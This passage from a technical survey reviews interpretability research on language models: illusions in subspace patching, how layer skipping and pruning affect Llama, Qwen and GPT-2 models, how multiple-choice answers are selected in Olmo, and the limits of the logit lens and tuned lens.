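Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that such a patch can change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. They call this an interpretability illusion, and demonstrate it with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

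The first hidden unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries the signal.

Suppose the receiver's input is 1 and the donor's is 5, and we patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's. Because the receiver and donor differ in the disconnected unit, patching along $v$ also moves the dormant unit from 0 to 2. Patching either of these units alone would not have changed the output.

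Ablating the same direction doesn't reveal the problem. Setting the state's component along $v$ to zero gives (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0, as if this direction carried the whole signal. Patching and ablation can therefore agree even when the model doesn't normally use what they change.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They looked for information about which of the two names came first, searching the hidden activation of the MLP in layer 8 and the residual stream after that layer, both at the last position. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it has the intended effect. The table shows the average fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its normal value. A fall of more than 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

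| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| the whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed, and patching the whole activation slightly favors the correct name. The output weights map at least 2,304 of the activation's 3,072 dimensions to zero, so many directions have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is weak evidence about what the MLP learned.

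The residual stream is less prone to the illusion than an MLP. At the last position, it contains everything that earlier layers have computed there, so no signal can go around the patch. With an MLP, signals can go around the patch through the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues expect a misleading direction in most MLPs between the component that writes a feature and the one that reads it. A layer-by-layer search with trained directions could then find the feature in a range of MLPs that don't use it.

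They also trained directions to replace one recalled fact with another in GPT-2 XL. Patching along these directions often worked, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. ROME's edits to an MLP's weights were close to this kind of intervention over a wide range of middle layers. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits work at layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact.

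### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a good description of what a model represents can also have a disconnected part. For example, they apply the test to the third unit of the tiny network, which carries the signal. Without its disconnected part, the patch moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the unit wrongly fails the test.

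That figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output does reach 5. But the illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, so the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues had themselves called the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden units gives the illusory direction the role of the genuine one. They argue that a real model is different because such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activation with the residual stream.

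Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7% but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failed result. Makelov and colleagues defend the logit difference as a measure because several components usually share a task, and three with effects of this size would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also note that each direction in the fact recall experiment was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it may only have learned to produce the donor's answer. This makes the experiment weak evidence about how the model represents facts, but it supports the warning that a successful patch isn't enough to show how the model works.

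The two groups largely agree on where the information is, and mainly dispute how to interpret a weaker effect inside an MLP. Wu and colleagues trained a direction for name order at each layer and counted how often patching along it gave the intended name. The rate was about 11% at the input to layer 8, 48% at that layer's attention output and 69% after the whole layer. It was near 0% at the inputs and outputs of the MLPs in every layer. The rise at layer 8 is consistent with the S-inhibition heads in the names circuit.

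### Comparing the two profiles across layers

The inserted value alone can give patching and ablation opposite depth profiles. Here is an invented model with three layers whose contributions to the margin simply add:

| Layer | Receiver | Donor | Effect of patching | Effect of zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | −2 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| middle | −0.5 | +1 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| late | 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 |

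Patching seems to show that the late layer matters most, while ablation seems to show that the early layer does. The curves cross even though no layer compensates for an ablated one, the layers don't interact, and what they do doesn't change. Patching the whole residual stream gives a third curve, with effects of 0, 1.5 and 3.5, because each patch includes everything added to the stream up to that point.

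The comparison would be fairer if ablation replaced each layer's output with its average over the donor and receiver prompts. In this model, the ablation effects would then be 0, 0.75 and 1, half the patching effects. If the two curves still had different shapes in a real model, the difference would more likely come from interactions with other layers than it did before, and less likely from the inserted values.

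The patch also has to work in the same direction as the ablation. An ablation usually damages a run in which the model would otherwise answer correctly, so it should be compared with a damaging patch. Comparing it with a restoring patch can shift the apparent centre of the computation by several layers, as in the names circuit. Patching in both directions at each layer also measures the interaction between the component and the rest of the run, but it takes four runs for each pair of prompts.

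A single-layer ablation curve doesn't capture interactions between the layers it compares. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated early MLPs in GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should prefer endings above 32. Removing the layer 1 MLP lowered the preference for correct endings by 0.37, and removing the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.52. Removing both lowered it by 1.11, more than the sum of 0.89. For layers 0 and 1, the joint effect was smaller than the sum. Adding single-layer effects can therefore understate the joint effect of one pair of neighbouring layers and overstate that of another in the same model.

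## Skipping whole layers in Llama 3.1 70B

In GPT-2 small, the effect of one MLP layer can depend on whether its neighbour is present. Csordás and colleagues studied this kind of dependence in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output and every later layer's contribution changed. If the model solves problems in steps, with late layers building on earlier results, skipping a layer should disrupt the layers that depend on it.

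### Measuring the effect of a skipped layer

The model first processes a text normally, and the researchers store the state $h_l$ on entry to each layer $l$. They then run the same text with layer $s$ skipped. If a bar marks the states in this second run, the relative change in what a later layer $l$ adds to the stream is

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1} - \bar h_l) \rVert_2}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert_2}$$

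A value of 0 means that layer $l$ adds the same vector with the skip as without it. If it normally adds (3, 4), a vector of length 5, and adds (3, 1) after the skip, the difference has length 3 and the relative change is 3/5 = 0.6.

Csordás and colleagues measure the change in the output as the length of the difference between the two lists of probabilities, $\lVert y - \bar y \rVert_2$. Moving a probability of 0.1 from one token to another gives 0.14, and moving a probability of 1 gives 1.41. They call this measure non-standard and chose it because it made the plots clearer.

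The texts were ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. Earlier studies had found that removing layers harms maths performance most. For each pair of layers, the researchers report the largest change at any token in any of the ten problems, because a model may need some late layers only rarely. One unusual token can therefore determine the value, so a high maximum doesn't show how often a layer matters. A low maximum is good evidence that a layer had little effect anywhere in the sample, though ten problems may miss a rare use.

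The second version of the experiment separates a layer's effect on the current token's prediction from its effect on later tokens' predictions. The researchers pick a random position $t_s$, skip the layer at all positions up to and including $t_s$, and measure the changes only at positions after $t_s$.

### Current and future tokens

With all tokens included, skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed the later layers' contributions, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Yet the late layers affected the output probabilities about as much as the early ones did. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers are important to the prediction but work mostly independently of each other.

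When effects were measured only on future tokens, skipping a layer in the second half of the model hardly affected later layers, except for a few at the very top. It also changed future predictions much less than skipping an early layer did. Later tokens therefore make little use of what the late layers add at earlier positions.

Part of this decline is unavoidable. A later token can use what layer $s$ adds only if attention in a higher layer reads it. With the layers numbered from 0 to 79, 69 layers could read what layer 10 adds, nine could read what layer 70 adds, and none could read what layer 79 adds. The last layer's effect on future tokens must therefore be exactly 0, as in any transformer. But the effect in Llama 3.1 70B is already small around the middle, which is informative because almost forty higher layers could still read the additions there.

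The growth of the residual stream also weakens late layers. If every layer added a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction, the fourth addition would be half as long as the resulting stream and the 64th an eighth as long. The relative size of the additions would then decline gradually, but in Llama 3.1 70B it is fairly steady through the first half, drops sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rises again in the last few layers.

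The additions change direction at about the same depth. Through much of the first half, they point partly against the existing stream, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing information. From the middle on, they point partly along it, which suggests the layers strengthen what is already there. Csordás and colleagues note that this measure can miss new information when a layer also erases or strengthens something.

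They infer that the late layers mainly refine a probability distribution, based on these results and on logit lens readings that approach the final prediction in the second half of the model. They consider this wasteful because most practical uses of a model depend only on its few most probable tokens.

The weak effect on future tokens applies only to internal states, because both runs use the same fixed text. When a model writes its own text, skipping a late layer can change which token it writes, and every later token then depends on the changed text. Skipping a late layer could therefore ruin the rest of a written solution even if it barely affects future tokens in this experiment.

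Llama 3.1 8B and 405B gave similar results to the 70B model. Instruction tuning slightly increased the importance of all layers in the 70B model, but the contrast between the halves remained. The contrast was weaker in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. In Qwen 3 32B, the late layers again had little effect on future tokens, but the early layers also seemed not to build on each other's results from earlier positions. Information began to move between positions on a large scale only around layer 40, and a single layer moved most of it.

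The pattern extends beyond text. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to 26 protein models from seven families, which predict amino acids instead of words. Many of these models can read in both directions, so the researchers skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect at others. Skipping late layers usually had little effect, and in most families the contrast between layers grew with model size. In ESM3, the weakest effects were mainly in the earliest layers. The non-autoregressive models also had a second range of weak effects early on, so late layers that refine an output aren't the only ones with little influence on other positions.

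### Erasing tokens and counting steps

Skipping a late layer leaves everything that earlier layers wrote at a token, and later positions may still be reading that. To test for this, Csordás and colleagues erased the whole state at one token after one layer, replacing it with an average state computed over many GSM8K tokens:

$$\bar h_{l+1}[t] := \tilde h_l$$

All other positions kept their states at that layer, and the later layers ran on the result. The researchers recorded the largest change in the probabilities at any answer token. This residual erasure is a mean ablation of one token's entire stream, and it shows the last layer at which the model's predictions still depend on that token.

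On a basic arithmetic question, all the tokens mattered about equally to Llama 3.1 8B's prediction until the middle of the model. Erasing them after that had little effect. If the model worked through the sum in order, the tokens for later steps should have mattered until later layers. Csordás and colleagues found no such delay and conclude that the model doesn't compose the steps. The results for a two-hop factual question were less clear, though erasure in the second half again had little effect. In the Qwen 3 models, the tokens mattered until later layers, but how late didn't depend on the step.

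Their conclusion is stronger than the erasure test supports. Residual erasure identifies the layer where the model last uses an input token. Several steps of computation could still follow at the last position, as in the calendar experiments, where the model combined the month and the interval after the handoff.

To look for deeper processing across many problems, the researchers computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

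$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

Here $e_l$ is the average effect of skipping layer $l$ on later layers at future positions. For example, if layers 1, 2 and 3 have importances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 1.7. The researchers compared difficulty levels in MATH, a set of competition problems, and numbers of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop factual questions, using 20 examples for each level. The score didn't rise with difficulty or the number of hops.

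This result is also weaker than it looks, because the importances are measured by effects on future tokens. If a harder problem made the model do more late processing for the current token only, the score would hardly change. The averages can also hide individual cases where the model works step by step, such as Gemma's use of "Texas" in the Dallas question.

The architecture doesn't force models to use a fixed depth. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, the models used later layers for later steps, especially when they weren't trained to predict the questions. This evidence comes from inspecting a few examples. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic had only a marginal effect.

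To test whether a deeper model does anything that a shallower one doesn't, they also trained linear maps from every layer of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. This fits the view that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more, smaller steps instead of adding new ones. However, the evidence comes from one pair of models, and a good linear match doesn't mean that two states contain exactly the same information.

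### Deleting, swapping and shuffling layers

Earlier experiments had shown that models tolerate missing layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They also swapped each pair of adjacent layers, and tested the altered models on a million tokens of ordinary text. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, except when the first layer was changed, which was catastrophic. Models with more layers tended to be more robust.

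Swapping middle layers did less damage than deleting one. If two adjacent layers add $f$ and $g$ to a stream $x$, the results are

$$\text{normal: } x + f(x) + g\big(x + f(x)\big)$$
$$\text{swapped: } x + g(x) + f\big(x + g(x)\big)$$
$$\text{first layer deleted: } x + g(x)$$

If neither layer's output depends on what the other adds, the first two results are identical, while the third lacks $f(x)$. A harmless swap therefore suggests that the two layers work independently on the same input. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the model's operations can happen in either order.

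Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged whole blocks of middle layers in Llama 2 7B without retraining it. They scored the model on five benchmarks and took the median, scaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is the intact model. From least to most harmful, the overall order was:

| Change to the middle layers | What the model does |
|---|---|
| looped parallel | runs them side by side, averages the results, and repeats this three times |
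| random order | runs each layer once in a shuffled order |
| reversed order | runs each layer once from top to bottom |
| parallel | runs them side by side once and averages the results |
| skipped | leaves them all out |
| repeated | runs copies of the centre layer in their place |

The model did better with the layers in the wrong order than without them, so a layer can evidently do some useful work on input from a layer other than the one that normally comes just before it. Random order did better than reversed order, probably because it keeps some pairs of layers in their original order.

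Sun and colleagues conclude from the last row that the middle layers do different things. This is probably true, but the result doesn't establish it. Replacing the other middle layers with copies of the centre one removes their work, but it also adds the same kind of vector repeatedly, giving the final layers input that didn't occur in training. That unfamiliar input can explain why repeating one layer is worse than skipping the block.

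Layer order mattered most for GSM8K and for ARC, a set of science exam questions. When the layers ran in parallel, scores collapsed on GSM8K but declined gradually on every other benchmark. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning tasks depend on some sequential work within a single pass through the model. Their suggestion conflicts with the claim that Llama 3.1 70B shows no composition, though the models and measures differ.

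How important the late layers look also depends on whether a study measures average or maximum effects. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports a deletion test in which only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer hardly changed perplexity, which reflects average error per token. Csordás and colleagues found that late layers matter as much as early ones, but they recorded the largest change at any token. A late layer could have a large effect on a few tokens and almost none on the rest.

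### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues used their deletion results, together with counts of certain neurons and measurements of attention, to propose four stages of inference:

| Stage | Rough location | Proposed work | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| detokenization | first layers | joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | deletion is catastrophic, and attention is mostly local |
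| feature engineering | rest of the first half | builds up information about meaning | probes improve while the provisional prediction hardly does |
| prediction ensembling | from about the middle | turns this information into candidate tokens | neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| residual sharpening | last layers | removes leftover information and adjusts confidence | neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

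Neurons that promote tokens are most common about 85% of the way through the model. Lad and colleagues think that many components contribute to the next-token prediction in the third stage, which would explain why the model still works when any one of them is removed.

Deleting layers supports only part of this scheme. It separates the first layer, and in some models the last, from the robust middle layers, but it doesn't reveal a boundary between the second and third stages. The evidence for that boundary comes mostly from neurons and provisional predictions. The future-token experiment in Llama 3.1 70B supports it independently, since it also shows a change near the middle of the model. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy, say that several stages can overlap, and warn that averages over many tokens may hide how the model processes a particular kind of token, such as a recalled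 fact.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the first layer

Skipping a layer can do both kinds of damage that Li and Janson distinguished. Later layers may lack a result they need, or they may process an unfamiliar state poorly. Self-repair would also change what later layers contribute. The strong effects of skipping early layers in Llama 3.1 70B are therefore weak evidence that later layers build on particular results. Using mean ablation instead of skipping would reduce this problem. The weak effects of skipping late layers are easier to interpret, since neither a missing result nor an unfamiliar input greatly disturbed the layers that followed.

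The first layer is an extreme case. Lad and colleagues regard it as an extension of the embedding, particularly in Pythia, where attention and the MLP run in parallel and the first MLP therefore sees only the current token. Without the first layer, the second receives raw embeddings, and the model's predictions become very uncertain. The embeddings also have a small norm compared with later states, so the first addition can change them greatly. A large drop in performance from skipping this layer shows that the rest of the network depends on its usual kind of input, but is only weak evidence of where the model computes an answer.

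Late layers can also matter for keeping the final state in its usual form. In *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers*, Glavas, Chataoui and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of running only some of the 24 layers in OPT-1.3B, an older model that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They either stopped after the first few layers or skipped layers spaced evenly through the model, always keeping the first. When both methods ran the same number of layers, skipping layers gave a final state closer to the full model's. Stopping early kept the intermediate states more accurate but concentrated the error at the top of the model, where it affects the next token. This supports the finding that late layers matter for the current token, though a final state closer to the full model's doesn't necessarily produce better text.

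Glavas and colleagues also measured how much a text's difficulty might matter. They generated each response with 4, 8, 12 and 24 layers, then chose the best combination in hindsight. An average of 5.6 layers was enough to match the full model's overlap with reference answers. This method has an unfair advantage because it can pick whichever of the four attempts came out best by luck.

### How much of the depth is effective

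Researchers use the term "effective depth" for the part of a model that does more than refine an existing prediction. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) compared effective depth across Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They also tested R1 distillations, which are versions that DeepSeek had trained further to write long chains of reasoning.

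They used three definitions. The first is the depth at which the layers' additions switch from opposing the stream to reinforcing it. The other two use the logit lens. The second is the depth at which the distance to the final prediction falls to half its maximum, and the third is the depth at which the overlap between the provisional and final top five tokens first exceeds 0.3. The table lists these as relative depths on GSM8K, with the instruction-tuned model first and the R1 version second.

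| Parameters (layers) | Additions reinforce the stream | Distance halves | Top-five overlap exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (28) | 0.75 / 0.61 | 0.82 / 0.07 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| 7B (28) | 0.75 / 0.61 | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.93 |
| 14B (48) | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.96 / 0.94 |
| 32B (64) | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.95 / 0.92 |

By the first definition, larger models use about the same share of their layers as smaller ones. The R1 versions don't use more of their layers than the instruction-tuned ones on any measure here, which suggests that they reason better because they write more text rather than because they process each token more deeply. Skipping layers gave similar results, with weaker effects in the second half of models of every size.

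The number of layers beyond the effective depth depends on the definition. For the 7B instruction-tuned model, effective depth ends at layer 20 by the first definition, which leaves seven layers, and at layer 26 by the third, which leaves one. The value of 0.07 for the smallest R1 model puts the end at layer 1, although the same model scores 0.75 and 0.89 on two other datasets by the same definition. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens measures are somewhat unstable.

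They also found little difference in effective depth between HellaSwag, a test of everyday understanding, and AIME24, a set of much harder maths problems. By the half-distance measure, it was greater on AIME24 for six of their twelve models, the same for three and slightly less for three. An average over a whole text may miss differences between its tokens, because even a hard solution contains many words that are easy to predict. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports such differences, with models settling on function words in early layers but needing later ones for content words, recalled facts and reasoning.

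### How the task and the scoring change the result

If late layers only refine a distribution, removing them should do little harm when only the top answer matters. Whether this holds depends on how researchers test it. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. When they scored answers by the likelihood the model gave each option, only removing the earliest layers did much harm. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops in score.

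One likely reason is that errors accumulate in written answers. If removing a layer caused a fatal mistake on 1% of tokens, independently of each other, only 5% of 300-token solutions would contain no such mistake. A likelihood test compares a few options once, so the same layer would look almost dispensable. Real mistakes aren't independent, and a model can correct some of them, but the difference between the two kinds of test still grows with the length of the answer.

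Removing certain layers from Qwen3-8B lowered its accuracy on GSM8K by more than 50 percentage points, with layers 6, 23 and 35 among the most damaging to remove. Removing single attention heads in layer 35 could lower accuracy by about 60 points, and Song and colleagues describe these as reasoning heads. But layer 35 is the last of the model's 36 layers, so it can't supply an intermediate result to another layer in the same forward pass. It can still determine which digit or word the model writes, and a wrong one can cause errors in later steps of the solution. The drops in accuracy therefore show that the model needs its last layer to write correct solutions, but not that this layer does the reasoning.

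Removing layers harms long solutions most. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed the layers of Qwen3-8B that change the direction of the residual stream least. Accuracy on MMLU fell gradually, while accuracy on AIME24, where solutions run to thousands of tokens, collapsed after one layer was removed and was near zero once 10% were gone. In a separate test that limited the length of the reasoning, the model still performed fairly well with one layer missing and collapsed with two or three, so the effect of removing a single layer is less certain. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so small differences are unreliable.

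Models with skipped layers often produced repetitive text or repeated doubts about correct steps. Changing the sampling method didn't fix this. These loops could cause written answers to fail even if the models could still calculate, so a calculation that needs only one token is a useful test.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", scoring only the first answer token. Removing single layers near the middle of the model substantially lowered its accuracy, even though it didn't have to write a chain of reasoning. The type of task therefore matters as well as the scoring method. The importance of the middle layers also fits the earlier finding that Llama-3-8B moves the numbers in a sum to the last position in layers 15 and 16, near mid-depth.

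The sensitive layers differed between models and tasks. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing layer 23 of 28 greatly increased the number of unmatched brackets in code. Removing layers near the sharpest drops in maths and coding scores left the text from Qwen and Llama otherwise largely intact. News summaries hardly suffered unless removing a layer damaged the text in general.

Fine-tuning can repair some of the damage. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then trained all the remaining weights on GSM8K solutions written by the intact versions. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.3% to 0.9% on GSM8K after pruning and recovered to 51.5% after training. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Mistral 7B, which scored 46.1% before pruning, recovered to only 11.3%. The score just after a deletion therefore understates what the remaining layers can learn to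 do. Some of the recovery may come from adapting to unfamiliar inputs and some from taking over the missing layers' work, but this test can't separate the two.

Much longer training may not reverse the loss either. Minitron, a publicly released version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers removed, had about 94 billion tokens of further training. Shrestha and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the intact model's responses, but it still did not reach the intact model's 58% accuracy on the one-token arithmetic questions. They treat this as suggestive evidence because Minitron lost more layers than their other models and was trained differently. Minitron's developers reported stronger results after additional stages of training on maths, code and instructions.

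## Multiple-choice answers read and patched layer by layer

A multiple-choice question also needs only one answer token, and researchers can follow the scores of its few candidates through every layer. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) read provisional predictions at the last position with the logit lens and patched states there between versions of the same question. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the effect of patching stands out at layer 24, but the right letter gains most of its logit-lens score later, at layers 26 and 29.

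### Moving the right answer from A to B

In the simplest task, the prompt contains the statement that corn is yellow, a question about the colour of corn, and four colours labelled A to D. The model only has to find "yellow" in the list and give its label, which requires no prior knowledge of corn. The researchers used 105 questions of this kind, plus 1,000 each from HellaSwag and MMLU. Three solved examples came before each question.

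For patching, Wiegreffe and colleagues paired prompts that ask the same question but list the right answer in different places, so that it is, for example, "B" in the donor prompt and "A" in the receiver. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions, then copied the whole state at the last position from donor to receiver, one layer at a time.

Patching a layer before 24 didn't change the receiver's answer. Patching layer 24 (relative depth 0.75) or any later layer made the model give the donor's letter. On HellaSwag, layers 22 and 23 also had a small effect. As with other handoffs, only the depth of this change is informative. Patching attention and MLP outputs separately showed that the effect came mainly from attention in layer 24, and within it from a single head.

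### Reading the letters with the logit lens

With $h_l$ as the state on entry to layer $l$, the logit lens computes

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\,W^{out}$$

This is the prediction the model would make if it skipped layer $l$ and every layer after it. In Olmo, the state after layer 24 doesn't yet clearly favour the right letter. Layers 26 and 29 raise that letter's score most, and layer 31 raises the scores of all tokens, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

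The same calculation works for single components because the model sums their outputs. At layer 29, both attention and the MLP strongly raise the answer letters' scores, but the MLP raises all four about equally. The correct letter's lead comes from attention in layers 26, 27 and 29. In each layer, at most four of the 32 heads noticeably affect any letter's score.

Both methods therefore indicate that a few attention heads select the answer. They also identify largely the same important layers for the easy colour questions as for the harder benchmarks, although Olmo is much less accurate on the benchmarks. The important layers differ between Olmo, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

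Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the model needs a couple of layers to turn the information at layer 24 into a higher score for a letter. They also patched from donor prompts that kept the right answer in the same position but used different labels, such as A to D in one prompt and 1 to 4 in the other. Patching then had its decisive effect at layer 29 instead of 24. One explanation they offer is that layer 24 supplies the position of the right answer in the list, and layer 29 supplies the label at that position.

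If so, a patch at layer 24 can produce "B" even though the patched state doesn't contain that letter. The state would point to the second option, and later heads would look up that option's label in the list in the prompt being patched. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small send a similar pointer to the name mover heads.

Results with unusual labels give some support to this account. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the lens showed Olmo first giving some probability to A, B, C and D. Olmo switched to the prompt's labels at layer 29, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, switched at layer 23. Both models may have selected a position in the list and begun to promote its usual label before retrieving the actual one.

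### Why the lens can mislead

The output matrix reads information only in the form that the last layer normally produces. Suppose layer 10 records the choice between A and B along a direction that the output matrix doesn't read, and layer 20 copies it to a direction that the matrix does read. The lens would show nothing until layer 20, even though the information was present from layer 10. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore treat a negative reading in an early layer as uninformative.

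*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* gives examples of such failures. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half of the layers is often the current input token, which is rarely a plausible next word.

Part of this preference for the current token can come from the architecture. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, applied the lens to Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 Wikipedia sequences and counted how often the lens's top five tokens included the current token or the next one. The matches shifted from the current token to the next one around layer 17. Gemma-2-2B uses the same vectors for its embeddings and its output matrix, so reading the embedding with the lens will almost always return the input token. The early matches therefore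 aren't evidence that the model is predicting a repeat.

The tuned lens corrects for the changing form of the states by adjusting each one before the output step:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ approximates the average contribution of the layers that the lens skips. The logit lens sets this contribution to zero. The matrix $A_l$ translates the directions used at layer $l$ into those used at the final layer. Researchers train one matrix and vector pair for each layer to match the model's final probabilities, keeping the model's weights fixed.

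Averaged over many texts, the logit lens gives some tokens too much probability and others too little. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias is 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By comparison, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. The tuned lens has a much lower bias and makes better predictions in every model tested.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* erased one direction at a time from the state at layer 18 of Pythia 410M to test whether the model depends on the same directions as the tuned lens. Directions that affected the lens's output more also tended to affect the model's output more, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This shows that the lens and the model are sensitive to similar directions, but not that the model has already formed the lens's prediction by layer 18.

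In another experiment in the paper, the researchers gave three models prompts whose solved examples had wrong answers. On a sentence-comparison task, the tuned lens's accuracy peaked at about 40 to 45% in an early layer, then fell to chance by the final layer. So information about the right answer was readable in earlier layers but didn't determine the output.

### Early guesses and trained lenses

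*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used the tuned lens to follow predictions on Wikipedia text in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. After the first layer of Pythia, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of these common early predictions had changed by the final output, as had nearly all early predictions of rare tokens. The paper describes this as guessing from word frequency and then refining the guess.

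The guess may come from the lens rather than the model. If a state holds almost no useful information, a lens trained to match the final probabilities does best by returning roughly their average, in which common words have the highest probabilities. To test for a bias, the researchers trained their own lens with updates for the most common token reduced a thousandfold. Common tokens still dominated its predictions at the early layers. This supports their view that the early states contain little information about the context, but it doesn't show that later layers receive a guess and revise it.

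The same fallback complicates the finding that models predict function words early. Determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at about layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20. But if the lens tends to rank "the" first whenever it has little information, it will seem to predict "the" early whenever that is the right word.

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They examined the correction matrices themselves, asking which directions in the state each matrix changes most and how similar these are in neighbouring layers. The similarity rose in the early layers, stayed high, and fell towards the end, which they divide into three phases:

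| Phase | Average share of layers | Proposed work |
|---|---|---|
| early | 20% | adds several candidate tokens to the state |
| middle | 59% | raises one candidate above the others |
| late | 21% | writes the winner in a form the output matrix can read |

In the middle phase, the trained lens ranked the model's eventual top token first at about 56% of positions, while the logit lens did so at only 3 to 10%. The logit lens figure rose to 30 to 50% in the late phase. A late rise in the logit lens, like the one in Olmo's multiple-choice answers, can therefore partly reflect a change in how the model represents its prediction.

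The number of phases depends partly on the method, which looks for one boundary in each half of the curve and would divide any curve with a single hump into three. The trained lens's success rate rises steadily across both boundaries. Lombardo and colleagues say that their evidence is correlational and that patching could test their interpretation. They also found that most of the extra layers in deeper models fall in the middle phase, while the other two hardly grow. If so, the same relative depth can fall in different phases in small and large models.

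### One word with two meanings

Ambiguous words provide another test besides multiple-choice questions, because the same word should lead to different predictions in different contexts. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, used sentence pairs such as "The fresh air smells very clean" and "The classical air plays beautifully". They compared the states and logit lens predictions at the ambiguous word, then swapped its state between the two sentences at each layer.

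The table shows results for words with unrelated meanings. Distance is the cosine distance between the two states, given as a mean for GPT-2 and as medians for the other models. Overlap is the share of the top ten predicted tokens that match the donor's after a swap in one direction. Each cell gives values for the early, middle and late layers.

| Model (layers) | Distance between states | Overlap after a swap |
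|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (12) | 0.07 / 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.34 / 0.79 / 0.97 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (28) | 0.48 / 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.28 / 0.73 / 0.95 |
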